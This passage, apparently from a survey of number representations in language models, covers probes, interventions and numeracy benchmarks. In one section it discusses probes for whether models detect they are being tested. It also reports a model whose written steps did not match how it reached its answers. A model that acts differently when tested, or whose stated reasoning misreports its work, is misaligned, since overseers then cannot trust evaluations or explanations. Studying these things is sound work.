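In the sinusoidal probe, *s*ₙ is a fixed list of sine and cosine values for *n*. Training sets the matrices *U* and *V*, which turn *s*ₙ and the embedding into two lists of 100 values for the probe to compare. Because *s*ₙ is fixed in advance for every number, the probe can score numbers absent from its training, and in the tests it had to choose among all 1,000. The fourth probe has the same form, but *s*ₙ contains the binary digits of *n*. If the sinusoidal probe did well only because it had more weights than a regression, the binary probe should have had a similar advantage.

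In nearly every model, the sinusoidal probe beat the binary probe and the two regressions. In the smallest Llama 3 model, which has about a billion parameters, the sinusoidal probe got only 0, 4, 977 and 999 wrong. Kadlčík and colleagues concluded that earlier work had underestimated how precisely models represent numbers because it had used unsuitable probes.

The exception was OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings show little sign of waves. The sinusoidal probe did poorly on it, yet the model got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong. Its embeddings may have a shape that none of the four probes fits, so the sinusoidal probe's poor result doesn't show that the model represents numbers badly.

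Single-token embeddings are simpler than the hidden states that Zhu and colleagues probed, so Štefánik and colleagues repeated the comparison on hidden states from every layer of six models, with numbers inside ordinary sentences. Sinusoidal probes did better than the other kinds, recovering more than 80% of the held-out numbers in all but two cases and more than 90% in most. A sinusoidal probe trained on a single middle layer of a small Llama model also worked well on the other layers, except the first and last.

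They also designed a stricter probe, in which each feature follows one sine wave:

score(*n*) = Σⱼ *a*ⱼ sin(φⱼ + *f*ⱼ *n*) · (*V* *h*)ⱼ

Because training sets only the height *a*, the starting point φ and the frequency *f* of each wave, the probe can learn from very few examples. Štefánik and colleagues therefore tried it on the days of the week and the months, training on all but one and testing on the one left out. In every model, it found six of the seven days and eleven of the twelve months, always missing Monday and January. When they reversed the lists, it missed Sunday and December instead, so the errors depended on position in the list rather than on the particular day or month. They suspect that the probe's formula fails at zero, the position of the first item.

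A general-purpose tool can mislead in the same way. Štefánik and colleagues tried one that translates a hidden state directly into the tokens it would lead the model to predict. It recovered the next-to-last piece of a long numeral at most half the time, while the sinusoidal probe recovered it 99% of the time.

### Whether different models learn the same waves

Štefánik and colleagues also compared number embeddings across eight models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Phi 4 families. Vectors from two models can't be matched entry by entry, so they measured how similar the embeddings of each pair of numbers were within each model and compared these similarities between models. For every pair of models, the similarities matched more closely for numbers than for a random sample of 1,000 other tokens. Some of the Phi models matched the rest less closely.

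They then ranked the frequencies in each model by strength, and the 63 strongest were the same in all eight. They chose 63 because it was the largest cut-off with perfect agreement, so the number deserves some caution. But random tokens agreed much less at that cut-off, so the choice doesn't fully explain the similarity. All eight models come from developers who train mostly on English text, and Štefánik and colleagues leave open whether a model trained mainly on Chinese or Japanese would have the same waves.

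### When a wave is not enough

A peak in the Fourier transform shows that the embeddings change with some period. *Convergent Evolution* proves that a linear probe can find a number's remainder after division by *T* better than chance only if the transform has some strength at period *T* or one of its overtones (*T*/2, *T*/3 and so on), but that even a strong peak doesn't guarantee the probe will succeed.

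The proof uses an embedding with a single entry. For remainders after division by 10, it is

*e*(*n*) = *A* · (*n* mod 10) + *B* · ⌊*n*/10⌋

where *n* mod 10 is the last digit and ⌊*n*/10⌋ is the rest of the number. Take *A* = 5 and *B* = 0.03. Then 47 becomes 35.12. Every number up to 999 that ends in 7 lies between 35 and 38, and the ones that end in 8 start at 40, so a linear probe can separate the last digits perfectly. Now take *B* = 31. The entry for 47 is 159, for 52 it is 165 and for 57 it is 190. Numbers ending in 7 are now scattered among all the others, and the best linear probe finds the last digit about 11% of the time, where guessing gets 10%. The strength at period 10 depends only on *A*, so it is the same in both cases.

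Real models can have this problem too. *Convergent Evolution* trained several networks on the same 10 billion tokens of English web text, including a transformer, the design behind most current language models, and an LSTM, an older design. The paper scores the probes with Cohen's κ, which is 0% for guessing and 100% for a perfect score:

κ = (accuracy − 1/*T*) / (1 − 1/*T*)

For the last digit, κ was 85% in the transformer and about zero in the LSTM, although the LSTM had the stronger peak at period 10.

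Even a list of how often each number occurs in the training text has peaks at 2, 5 and 10. Ni notes that round numbers are overrepresented in such text, which would produce peaks like these. When the researchers replaced every number in the text with a random one, keeping each number's overall frequency the same, the peaks in the transformer survived but κ fell to chance. When they moved whole runs of numbers from one document to another, κ for the last digit fell from 85.4% to 28.8%. This suggests that number frequencies alone can produce the peaks, while how well a probe can read remainders depends largely on the text around the numbers.

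The same probe worked well on the embeddings of large pre-trained models. The table shows κ for remainders after division by five numbers. A negative value means the probe did slightly worse than guessing.

| Model | 2 | 5 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 99.4% | 98.5% | 99.9% | −3.5% | −9.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 100.0% | 99.7% | 99.8% | 34.3% | −7.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.8% | −10.2% |
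| DeepSeek-V3 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.8% | 84.4% |

Even the smallest model represents remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, which depend only on the last digit. Only some of the larger or newer models represent the other remainders.

The number system can also shape the waves. When the researchers trained transformers only on base-15 addition, the probes could read remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15, but they could read none when the training was in base 16. This is probably because 10 and 15 are products of two numbers with no common factor (2 × 5 and 3 × 5), which lets a model split the problem into smaller ones, while 16 can't be factored this way.

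### A rough size and exact remainders

The three shapes overlap. For the units digit, Levy and Geva's circle is the same as a wave of period 10, and both place 47 at 252°. Circles and waves differ for the tens digit. From 40 to 49, a circle for the tens digit stays at 144°, while a wave of period 100 moves from 144° to 176.4°.

Even so, a probe for the tens digit would work on the wave. If it turns every angle back by 16.2°, the average difference, no number is more than 16.2° from the right digit, and rounding allows an error of 18°. The high accuracy of the digit probes therefore doesn't prove that models have separate circles for the tens and hundreds. One could check whether the errors fall mostly on numbers ending in 0 or 9, where a probe reading a wave has the least room for error.

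Remainders after division by 3 are clearer evidence. A linear probe on separate digit circles adds up one contribution per digit, and no such sum can get this remainder right almost every time. Whether a number ending in 1 leaves 0, 1 or 2 depends on its other digits, as with 21, 31 and 11. Yet a linear probe recovered the remainder almost perfectly from the embeddings of Llama 3 8B, the model in which Levy and Geva found their circles. Its embeddings must therefore contain more than separate digits, and more than the four periods that Kantamneni and Tegmark used, none of which gives remainders for 3.

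A model could represent a number's rough size along a line and combine it with exact remainders, much as in the example of 47. Linear probes would then recover the rough size but not the exact value, digit probes would recover the remainders in decimal form, and sinusoidal probes would recover both the size and the remainders. Over a limited range, a very slow wave is hard to tell from a line, so the rough size might actually be represented as a wave.

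Zhou and colleagues obtained the most direct evidence for this. They trained GPT-2-XL further on sums of numbers up to 260, until it got 99.7% of new sums right. They then removed either the slow waves, with periods longer than about 10, or the fast ones from the outputs of its layers. Accuracy fell to 5.9% without the slow waves and to 27.1% without the fast ones. Removing slow waves from only the feed-forward components led to answers that were wrong by 10, 50 or 100 but had the right last digit. Removing fast waves from only the attention components led to errors smaller than 6. In this model, then, slow waves supplied the size of the answer and fast waves its last digit. Finding out whether other models divide the work this way would require similar interventions on them.

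Commercial models' mistakes also fit this account. All the wrong sums that Zhou and colleagues collected from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were off by a multiple of 10, as were 87% of those from PaLM 2. This evidence is weaker, because a model that added digit by digit and sometimes failed to carry would make similar mistakes.

The evidence for this account comes mostly from numbers up to 999. *Convergent Evolution* extended it to numbers up to 999,999 by probing the hidden state of the last token in models such as Llama 3 8B and GPT-2. Probes could still read remainders for 10 and 100 almost perfectly, and κ for 1,000 was between 88% and 99%. There is less evidence for longer numerals. None of these studies tested all three kinds of probe on the same vectors with the same score. Kadlčík and colleagues compared lines with waves, and Levy and Geva compared lines with digits.

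### The claim that number embeddings have no order

Ni's survey, published in August 2026, repeats a claim from *xVal* (2023) that number embeddings are discontinuous. *xVal* proposed representing every number in scientific data by a single token whose embedding varies smoothly with the value. According to Ni, it also applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, to ordinary number embeddings, and the embeddings of successive integers were not in order. Ni adds that later probes could partly recover a number's size from deeper hidden states, but that size was not clearly present in the embeddings.

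The observation may well be correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. If waves account for much of the variation, the positions of successive numbers along the main directions will rise and fall repeatedly instead of changing steadily. Kadlčík and colleagues saw such wave-like patterns when they applied the same analysis to most of their models. The range of numbers plotted matters too. The main direction in GPT-J's hidden states was nearly linear up to 99 and then jumped, so a plot of the numbers up to 360 would look disordered even though a plot of the first hundred does not.

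A probe tested on held-out numbers is a better guide than such a plot. Probes recovered rough sizes from GloVe vectors in 2019, and the sinusoidal probe has since recovered exact values from the embeddings of most of the models tested. Ni is right that a model's design doesn't force the vector for 10 to lie near the vector for 11. Models have to learn any order from text, and they can learn it unevenly. For example, the sinusoidal probe got four numbers wrong in the smallest Llama 3 model.

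## Checking that the model uses what the probe finds

A probe can recover 47 from a hidden state even if the model never uses that 47. The probe may have learned the task from the thousands of correct answers it trains on. It may rely on something correlated with a number's size, such as how many digits the numeral has or how often it occurs in text. Or the hidden state may contain the number, but later layers may not use it. Researchers have a check for each problem, ranging from simple comparisons with a baseline to more demanding tests that change the model's hidden state and observe the effect on its output.

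### Baselines for length and frequency

Wallace and colleagues and Kadlčík and colleagues used random vectors and shuffled values as baselines, which reveal when a probe is only memorizing. An untrained copy of the model is a stricter baseline, because its hidden states still depend on the digits. But none of these baselines shows whether a probe has found a number's size or something else that varies with it.

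A probe for magnitude may be picking up a property that varies with magnitude, such as a numeral's length or frequency. In text, a number *n* appears roughly in proportion to 1/*n*, an approximation that Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) use in a derivation in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* The logarithm of its frequency is then a constant minus log *n*. If a vector recorded only how common a numeral was, a linear probe could still predict log magnitude from it almost perfectly.

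Smaller numbers are usually more common than larger ones, but round numbers are an exception, and 1,000 is much more common than 1,001. A probe that relied on frequency should therefore underestimate 1,000. A researcher can look for such errors, or fit a regression on length and frequency alone and count only the improvement from adding the hidden state.

### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied how much of a probe's score comes from the probe itself. Their probes used vectors from ELMo to label each word of an English text with one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo had learned nothing about these tags, so a probe could do well only by memorizing which tag went with which word. They defined a probe's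 selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. Its extra 0.1 points on the real task are poor evidence about what ELMo represents, because it could memorize much more than the linear probe. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units lowered the control score to 80.6% and the real score only to 97.2%.

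Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes did slightly better on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words may be easier to identify from the first layer.

A control task for numbers could assign 47 a random value, such as 812, and use that value in every sentence. A probe can't predict this value if 47 was held out of its training data, so a control task is most useful when an experiment holds out sentences but not numbers.

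Some papers have criticized control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controlled baselines but objects that random tags look nothing like language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is to memorize the tags and guess the most common one for unknown words. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that random tags must be absent from the vectors.

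*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the length of the shortest description of the correct labels that can be made using the probe. This length grows if the probe has to memorize. Low selectivity is still a useful warning, but high selectivity can't show that the model uses the information.

### New wordings

A probe can also depend on how the researcher phrased the prompt. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, showed that this can be a serious problem in research on whether models detect that they are being tested. The usual method subtracts the average hidden state for ordinary prompts from the average for prompts that announce a test, then scores how well the resulting direction separates new cases.

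Noël wrote six ways of announcing a test and six ways of suggesting ordinary use, and put all 36 combinations around identical task text. Across four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, the correlation between the score and model size was +0.94 with one combination, −0.02 with another and −0.82 with a third. These three differed only in how they suggested ordinary use. Two published studies had disagreed about whether the score rises or falls with size, and both results fall within the range Noël found.

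Comparing models with a single wording had a reliability of 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. Noël estimates that unlimited test questions would raise this only to 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541.

Probes for numbers have the same weakness. Yuchi and colleagues' probe had a median error of 2.3% on artificial questions and 19.06% on scientific papers. They attribute the low error on the artificial questions to overfitting to a single wording.

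Some probes do work in settings they weren't trained on. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) trained probes on bare sums to detect when a model was getting the answer wrong. The same probes were about 85% accurate on step-by-step solutions, nearly as accurate as probes trained on such solutions. This change of setting may have been smaller, since step-by-step solutions contain sums written much like the bare ones. To test how well a probe works in new settings, a researcher has to leave some wordings out of its training, as well as some numbers.

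### The same number in another notation

If a direction in the hidden state represents a number's size, a probe should give the same estimate for 580 and 5.8 × 10². Yuchi and colleagues trained a probe only on ordinary decimal numerals, and its *R*² on scientific notation was 0.56. A probe trained on scientific notation had an *R*² of 0.34 on decimals. But a probe trained on both notations together reached more than 0.998.

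The low scores don't prove that the model keeps two separate scales. A probe with thousands of weights can fit one notation in many ways, and most of them rely partly on features that the other notation lacks. Yuchi and colleagues make a similar point, that data of only one kind don't determine a unique probe.

The high score doesn't prove that there is a single scale either. One direction might follow the size of decimals and stay constant for scientific notation, while another does the reverse, and a linear probe could score well by adding the two. A better test would be to try the joint probe on a notation it wasn't trained on, such as number words.

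Wu and colleagues compared digits with number words in single neurons, the units of a model's feed-forward components. They gave 17 models, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, the sentence "The number is *n*" for every *n* from 1 to 40. In every model, the best neuron's activity had a correlation of 0.68 to 0.98 with the number, measured on numbers not used to pick that neuron. Testing on separate numbers matters when there are thousands of neurons to choose from. When they looked for neurons that responded to a concept such as Paris, the selectivity of the best ones fell by about half on new examples.

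The response shapes that the researchers found depended on how they chose the neurons. Some neurons' responses rise or fall steadily with the number, while others are bell-shaped, peaking at a number such as 18. Ranking neurons by their linear correlation with *n* selected no bell-shaped ones in any model, because a curve that rises and then falls has a low linear correlation. When Wu and colleagues ranked neurons by how well a quadratic curve fitted them, up to 43% of the top 30 were bell-shaped, depending on the model. A study that used only the linear ranking could have reported that models represent numbers only with steadily rising neurons.

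Wu and colleagues then checked whether the bell-shaped neurons responded to "seventeen" as they did to "17". In the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, the average correlation between a neuron's responses to digits and to words was 0.59 to 0.70. Randomly chosen neurons in the same models scored 0.30 to 0.51, which makes this result less impressive. In Qwen3-14B the correlation was 0.01, so its bell-shaped neurons were probably responding to digit tokens and not to the number. They recorded the neurons without switching them off, so we still don't know whether the models use them.

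### Comparing 570 with 580

To compare probes with the models' own answers, Yuchi and colleagues made 11,200 pairs of numerals, 1,400 for each length from two to nine digits, and wrote one numeral of each pair in scientific notation. They used 8,000 pairs for training, 1,600 for validation and 1,600 for testing.

Two numbers can be compared by estimating the size of each from the hidden states with a probe and checking which estimate is larger. This works for 570 and 5,800 but not for 570 and 580, which differ by 1.75%, less than the probe's median error of 2.3%. If the errors were independent and followed a bell curve, the probe would put 570 and 580 in the right order about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The measured results were worse. In every model, the method was at chance for numbers less than about 15% apart.

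Yuchi and colleagues therefore trained another probe on the hidden state at the end of the question, to predict directly which number was larger. It was right more than 90% of the time in every model. It also made more mistakes on close pairs, but in four of the seven models it was much more accurate on them than a comparison of the two estimates. Those four models had apparently compared the numbers themselves, and the probe read the result from the hidden state.

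When Yuchi and colleagues asked the same models for the answer, with one worked example, accuracy was between 50% and 70%. They then trained the models further on such questions, in two ways. One was ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers. The other used

loss = loss on the answer + 0.02 × loss of the probe

so that training also rewarded hidden states from which a linear probe could pick the larger number. They applied the probe's loss at a layer 90% of the way through the model.

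| Model | Probe | Model's own answers | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with the probe's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 95.62% | 57.81% | 86.69% | 89.69% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 97.38% | 64.19% | 84.06% | 95.19% |
| Llama-2-7B | 98.44% | 50.81% | 94.44% | 94.56% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 94.81% | 55.06% | 96.44% | 95.81% |
| Mistral-7B | 96.44% | 50.00% | 95.69% | 99.31% |
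| OLMo-2-7B | 93.50% | 53.44% | 87.75% | 90.25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.88% | 70.00% | 96.19% | 99.00% |
| Average | 96.44% | 57.33% | 91.61% | 94.83% |

Part of the gap between the probes' accuracy and the accuracy of the models' answers came from the prompt. Llama-2-7B always chose the number in the position where the worked example had the right answer, and when Yuchi and colleagues swapped the numbers in the example, its choices switched too. All the models improved when given up to five examples. Even so, the small models stayed near chance on numbers less than about 7% apart, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini got 75% to 85% of those comparisons right.

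Ordinary fine-tuning removed about four fifths of the errors. Adding the probe's loss removed more than a third of the rest on average, although it made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct slightly worse. Yuchi and colleagues take this as evidence that better internal representations cause better answers. The evidence is limited because the test questions had the same format and number lengths as the training questions. Fine-tuning also changes the model, so a gain afterwards doesn't show that the original model used the information the probe found. Yuchi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not alter hidden states while the models were answering.

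### Six months after August

A causal intervention tests whether the model uses the information a probe finds. The researcher changes a hidden state in a chosen way, predicts how the answer should change if the model uses that information, and then lets the model finish.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) used interventions to find out how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" Probes had shown that hidden states for the months lie on a circle, in calendar order. The model might therefore take six steps around the circle from August, or it might add 6 and 8 to get 14 and then convert 14 to February.

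They first located the month inside the hidden state. Take the question "two months after April", whose answer is June, and a second question, "six months after October". The intervention replaces part of the first question's hidden state, *h*ₒ, with the matching part of the second question's, *h*꜀:

*h* = *h*ₒ + *R*(*R*ᵀ*h*꜀ − *R*ᵀ*h*ₒ)

The swap changes the hidden state only along a few directions, eight for the months, which are the columns of the matrix *R*. If these directions contain the starting month, the model should now count two months from October and answer December. Feucht and colleagues trained *R* to make such swaps succeed and then scored it on test questions.

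Swapping the month or the number of months to add just before the feed-forward component of layer 18 had the predicted effect more than 95% of the time. Just after that component, the success rate for swapping the month was about 80 percentage points lower, which suggests that the component had combined the month and the number.

They then swapped hidden states between different tasks. When they put the relevant part of the hidden state for "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. For questions about months, weekdays and hours, these swaps gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time. For months, the swaps did so about as often as the model answers ordinary questions correctly.

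They also did the reverse, putting the result from "six months after August" into an addition prompt. In more than 60% of such swaps, the model gave the predicted sum, 14, or that sum plus 100, and the swap never made it more likely to name a month. Even when the result came from a month question that the model had got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", 63% of the swaps produced the right sum, here 30. So the model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the sum into a month.

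Feucht and colleagues also used wave probes, trained only on addition, to try to change the model's answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours. In "four months after March", the sum is 7. Changing it to 6 means moving the period-10 wave from 252° to 216° and the period-5 wave from 144° to 72°, which should change the answer from July to June. These edits shifted the answers towards the chosen targets on all three kinds of question. The researchers had to make the waves ten times their natural size, though, so other parts of the hidden state probably matter too.

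Most of the adding took place in 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the feed-forward component at layer 18. Switching them off cut the model's accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in that component cut it only to 86%.

Probes found the circle of months at the word "August", but the model did not use it to combine the month and the offset. The model had combined them by layer 18 at the end of the question, where probes could not reliably find a circle until layers 22 to 25. Anyone relying on the circle probe alone would probably have concluded that the model counts around the calendar. The experiments covered one model, and only questions that add forward in time.

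Interventions can also mislead. Wu and colleagues studied steering, which means adding a direction to the hidden state to change the output, for concepts such as Paris and dolphins. When they added each direction at a fixed strength, larger Qwen3 models seemed easier to steer. But the same strength moved the hidden state by 12% to 27% of its length, depending on the model. When they instead set the strength as a fraction of that length, and chose the layer and strength on held-out concepts, steering worked in every model, with no significant trend across model sizes. They also required that random directions have no such effect. Any intervention on a number direction needs the same control.

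### 110 centimetres or 1.2 metres

Interventions can also show that a model relies on something rougher than what its hidden states contain. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked seven Qwen and Olmo models questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" The sensible method is to convert both lengths to one unit and compare. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, with metres as the base unit, the difference is

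log 110 − log 1.2 + log 0.01 − log 1 ≈ 2.04 − 0.08 − 2 − 0 = −0.04

and the minus sign means that 1.2 m is longer. The models did well when this margin was far from zero and badly when it was close to zero.

To find out why, Sasaki and colleagues fitted regressions that predicted how strongly a model preferred one answer from different sets of clues. The table shows *R*² on held-out questions for Qwen3-4B-Base and metric lengths. Close pairs have a margin between −0.2 and 0.2, so the longer length is at most about 1.6 times the shorter.

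| What the regression used | All pairs | Close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The margin | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Both lengths in one unit | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| Which numeral is larger and which unit is larger | 0.817 | 0.763 |

The last row uses only two yes-or-no clues, yet on close pairs it predicts the model's preferences far better than the true lengths do. In the example, 110 is the larger numeral but the metre is the larger unit, so the two clues favour different lengths. The models went wrong on pairs like this.

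Sasaki and colleagues confirmed this with interventions like those on the months. They took the difference between the numerals from one question and the difference between the units from another, and inserted both into a third question. At every layer they reported, this changed the answer as predicted more often than swapping the two lengths in a common unit did.

Swapping the lengths in a common unit still did better than chance, so the hidden states contain them to some extent. A probe for length in metres might therefore succeed, although the model's answers depend more on the two rough clues. The researchers could compare only the explanations they had thought of, and they don't claim to have found the model's full method.

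### Readable numbers and longer sums

Štefánik and colleagues found that making the wave representations of numbers in a model's hidden states more regular could reduce its arithmetic errors. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, tested how far such improvements extend.

Researchers trained two versions of Llama 3.2 1B on additions with numbers of up to 15 digits. One version trained on plain text. For the other, they added a vector built from waves and log magnitude to each numeral's embeddings, and during training they rewarded hidden states that revealed digits, answer length and carrying. Both versions wrote their answers as ordinary text. The researchers then tested whether a linear probe could read the last digit of the sum from the hidden state just before the answer, for numbers up to 999.

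| Training | Last digit of the sum, read by the probe | Sums of numbers up to 15 digits | 16–17 digits | 18–19 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 12.7% | 94.44% | 0.10% | 0.00% |
| With added number features | 84.8% | 97.69% | 26.65% | 0.10% |

Guessing the last digit would be right 10% of the time. With the added features, the probe could usually read the last digit, and the model got some slightly longer sums right, but the model failed almost completely at 18 digits. The top row also shows that a failed probe doesn't prove the model lacks the information. There, the probe found almost nothing about the last digit, yet the model got 94% of the sums within its training range right, so it must have worked out those digits somewhere this probe did not reach.

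Barman and colleagues conclude only that better internal access to numbers is not enough for stable calculation on longer ones. Longer numerals are harder both to represent and to add, and the probe, which covered numbers up to 999, can't separate the two problems. Another kind of added structure, marking which column each digit belonged to, did help. Qwen3-0.6B, which they trained on up to 20 digits, scored 10.35% on sums of 23- and 24-digit numbers with the added features and 34.20% with the column markings.

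A model's written steps, like a probe's results, can be a poor guide to how the model gets its answer. Barman and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B a rule for adding column by column and asked it to write down every step. It got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but the steps were also right in only 24 of those 90. For 55,900 + 40,560, it wrote 0 as the result of every column and then gave the correct answer, 96,460.

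## Testing numeracy by asking questions

A behavioural test of addition consists of a list of sums, a wording for the question and a rule for marking the replies. These details can affect the score more than the choice of model does. Singh and Strouse asked two OpenAI models from March 2023 to add numbers with seven to nine digits. GPT-4 got 84.4% right and the weaker GPT-3.5 got 75.6%, but GPT-3.5 got 97.8% right when they wrote the numerals with commas.

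### Choosing the questions

School word problems are a convenient source of questions but a poor test of numeracy. *Number Cookbook* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) cites one in which Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. A model that gets the total wrong may have misunderstood the story, picked the wrong operation or miscalculated 48 + 24. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) raises the same objection to GSM8K, the widely used set containing this problem. Exam questions also tend to have easy numbers, because examiners choose ones that give whole-number answers.

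A numeracy test usually covers one operation at a time, such as addition, in a chosen notation and over a range of number lengths. About 90% of numbers drawn at random from 1 to 1,000,000 have six digits, so it is better to fix the length first and then draw a number of that length. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI-rithmetic* for every length from 1 to 100 digits, with 100 sums at each length. At an accuracy of 80%, 100 questions give a standard error of 4 percentage points, so small differences between neighbouring lengths could easily be due to chance.

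Their prompt was "What is A + B? Write just the answer." They tried several others, and none did significantly better, but researchers can't assume this will always be true. *Evaluating Numeracy of Language Models as a Natural Language Inference Task* (Mahendra, Spina and colleagues, 2025) compared three prompts on Llama 2 and used the best one for all the large language models in the study, which may have favoured those similar to Llama 2. *Can LLMs subtract numbers?* (Jobanputra, Walter and colleagues, 2025) put every problem in five wordings and averaged the results, which is safer.

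The researcher also has to decide whether the model may write out its working or run code. Yang and colleagues allowed neither, because they wanted to measure what a model can do unaided and because calling a tool for every number slows it down. A model that may write out its working can add column by column, and one that can run code only has to copy the numbers into the code correctly. All three are reasonable tests, but their scores aren't comparable.

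Finally, a program has to find the answer in the model's reply. Bie and colleagues' program removes commas and looks for the string of digits closest to the correct sum. If the sum is 1234, it accepts the reply "Maybe the answer is 1234, but really it is 9999" and rejects "1 234", although a space is a normal way to group digits in French.

### Exact match and digit match

Exact match counts an answer as right only if it equals the reference answer. Yang and colleagues also report digit match, the share of the reference answer's digits the model got right. They line up whole-number parts from the right and decimal parts from the left, and count missing digits as errors. In their example, the correct answer is 31415.92653582 and the model's answer is 425.925535321, so 8 of the 13 digits match.

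| Correct | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 | . | 9 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 2 | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | | | 4 | 2 | 5 | . | 9 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Right? | no | no | yes | no | yes | | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | |

The exact match is 0. The digit match is 8/13, or 0.62, and ignores the extra 1 at the end. A third measure, the difference in length, counts that digit. It is 3 here, because the whole-number part is two digits too short and the decimal part is one digit too long.

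Digit match shows whether a model gets most of a long answer right, but not how close the answer is to the correct one. The model's answer in the example is about 74 times too small and still scores 0.62. An answer of 2999 when the correct one is 3000 would score 0, although it is off by only 0.03%. A researcher can measure closeness with the relative error, |ŷ − *y*| / *y*, where ŷ is the model's answer and *y* is the correct one.

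### Seventeen school tasks

Yang and colleagues took their tasks from the Chinese primary and secondary school curriculum. The 17 tasks fall into four groups: arithmetic, comparison, work with single digits (such as finding the *i*-th digit of a number) and conversion between notations. The notations are whole numbers, decimals, fractions and scientific notation. Leaving out combinations of task and notation that make no sense or are too complex, 41 remain. Each has 1,000 questions per length.

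The best model they tested was GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024. Its accuracy on addition fell steeply with length.

| GPT-4o, exact match | 1–4 digits | 5–8 | 9–14 | 15–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding whole numbers | nearly 100% | 80% | about 40% | 15% |
| Adding decimals | 90% | 60% | 15% | under 5% |

The models' average accuracy on fractions and scientific notation was below 20% even for the shortest numbers. When asked for a particular digit of the longest numerals, GPT-4o was right 20% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

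The models unexpectedly did better on the hard version of "which number is larger?" than on the ordinary one. The two numbers in the hard version have the same length and share their first digits, while those in the ordinary version often differ in length. A person would look at the lengths first, but the models were also bad at saying how long a numeral was. Yang and colleagues suspect that the models compare numbers digit by digit, which is easier when the digits already line up.

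Yang and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B further on their tasks. After 800 training steps it matched or beat GPT-4o on several of them, including adding decimals, so a lack of varied training on numbers probably explains some of the failures. The training barely improved its performance on questions about single digits.

### Numbers in tables and sentences

*Exposing Numeracy Gaps* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces NumericBench, a benchmark meant to test models on numbers as people meet them at work. It includes lists of numbers, share prices and weather records. A typical question asks on how many days a share closed higher than it opened. Most questions offer eight choices, so random guessing gets 12.5% of those right on average.

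GPT-4o scored 41.7% when it had to find a number in a list, 64.2% when it had to compare values in the weather records, and 11.6% when it had to summarize a list, for example by averaging. Three undergraduates got everything right except when they had to predict the next number in a sequence, where they scored 52.6%. GPT-4o also had to count the numbers in strings such as "effV2x98o7Lo", which contains three. It was right 18.2% of the time for strings of 50 characters and 4.2% of the time for strings of 200.

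The share and weather questions came with about 27,000 tokens of data, so they test the ability to search a long text as much as numeracy. Accuracy was generally lower on longer texts, and most models got worse when Li and colleagues added columns that the question didn't need. They left out OpenAI's o1 and other models trained to reason at length, partly because of the cost, so these results describe 2024 models without that training.

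Mahendra and colleagues tested models with 18,243 pairs of sentences instead of tables. The model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or could be either true or false. For example, if Sam had 9 dimes and his dad gave him 7, then "Sam has 16 dimes now" follows and "Sam has 7 dimes now" is a contradiction. If his dad gave him "more dimes", then "Sam has 16 dimes now" could be either true or false.

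The evaluation covered 49 open models with up to 12 billion parameters. The table shows the accuracy of four of them. DeBERTa-v3 had already been trained on this kind of sentence pair, and the other three are larger models trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Arithmetic | "More than", "less than" | Comparing two quantities | Digits and words (16, sixteen) | Units (40 mm, 4 cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
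| DeBERTa-v3 | 45.1% | 68.9% | 79.5% | 97.3% | 88.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 65.1% | 63.2% | 70.3% | 88.5% | 77.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.5% | 57.6% | 72.2% | 93.0% | 83.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 61.9% | 63.1% | 72.9% | 96.5% | 85.1% |

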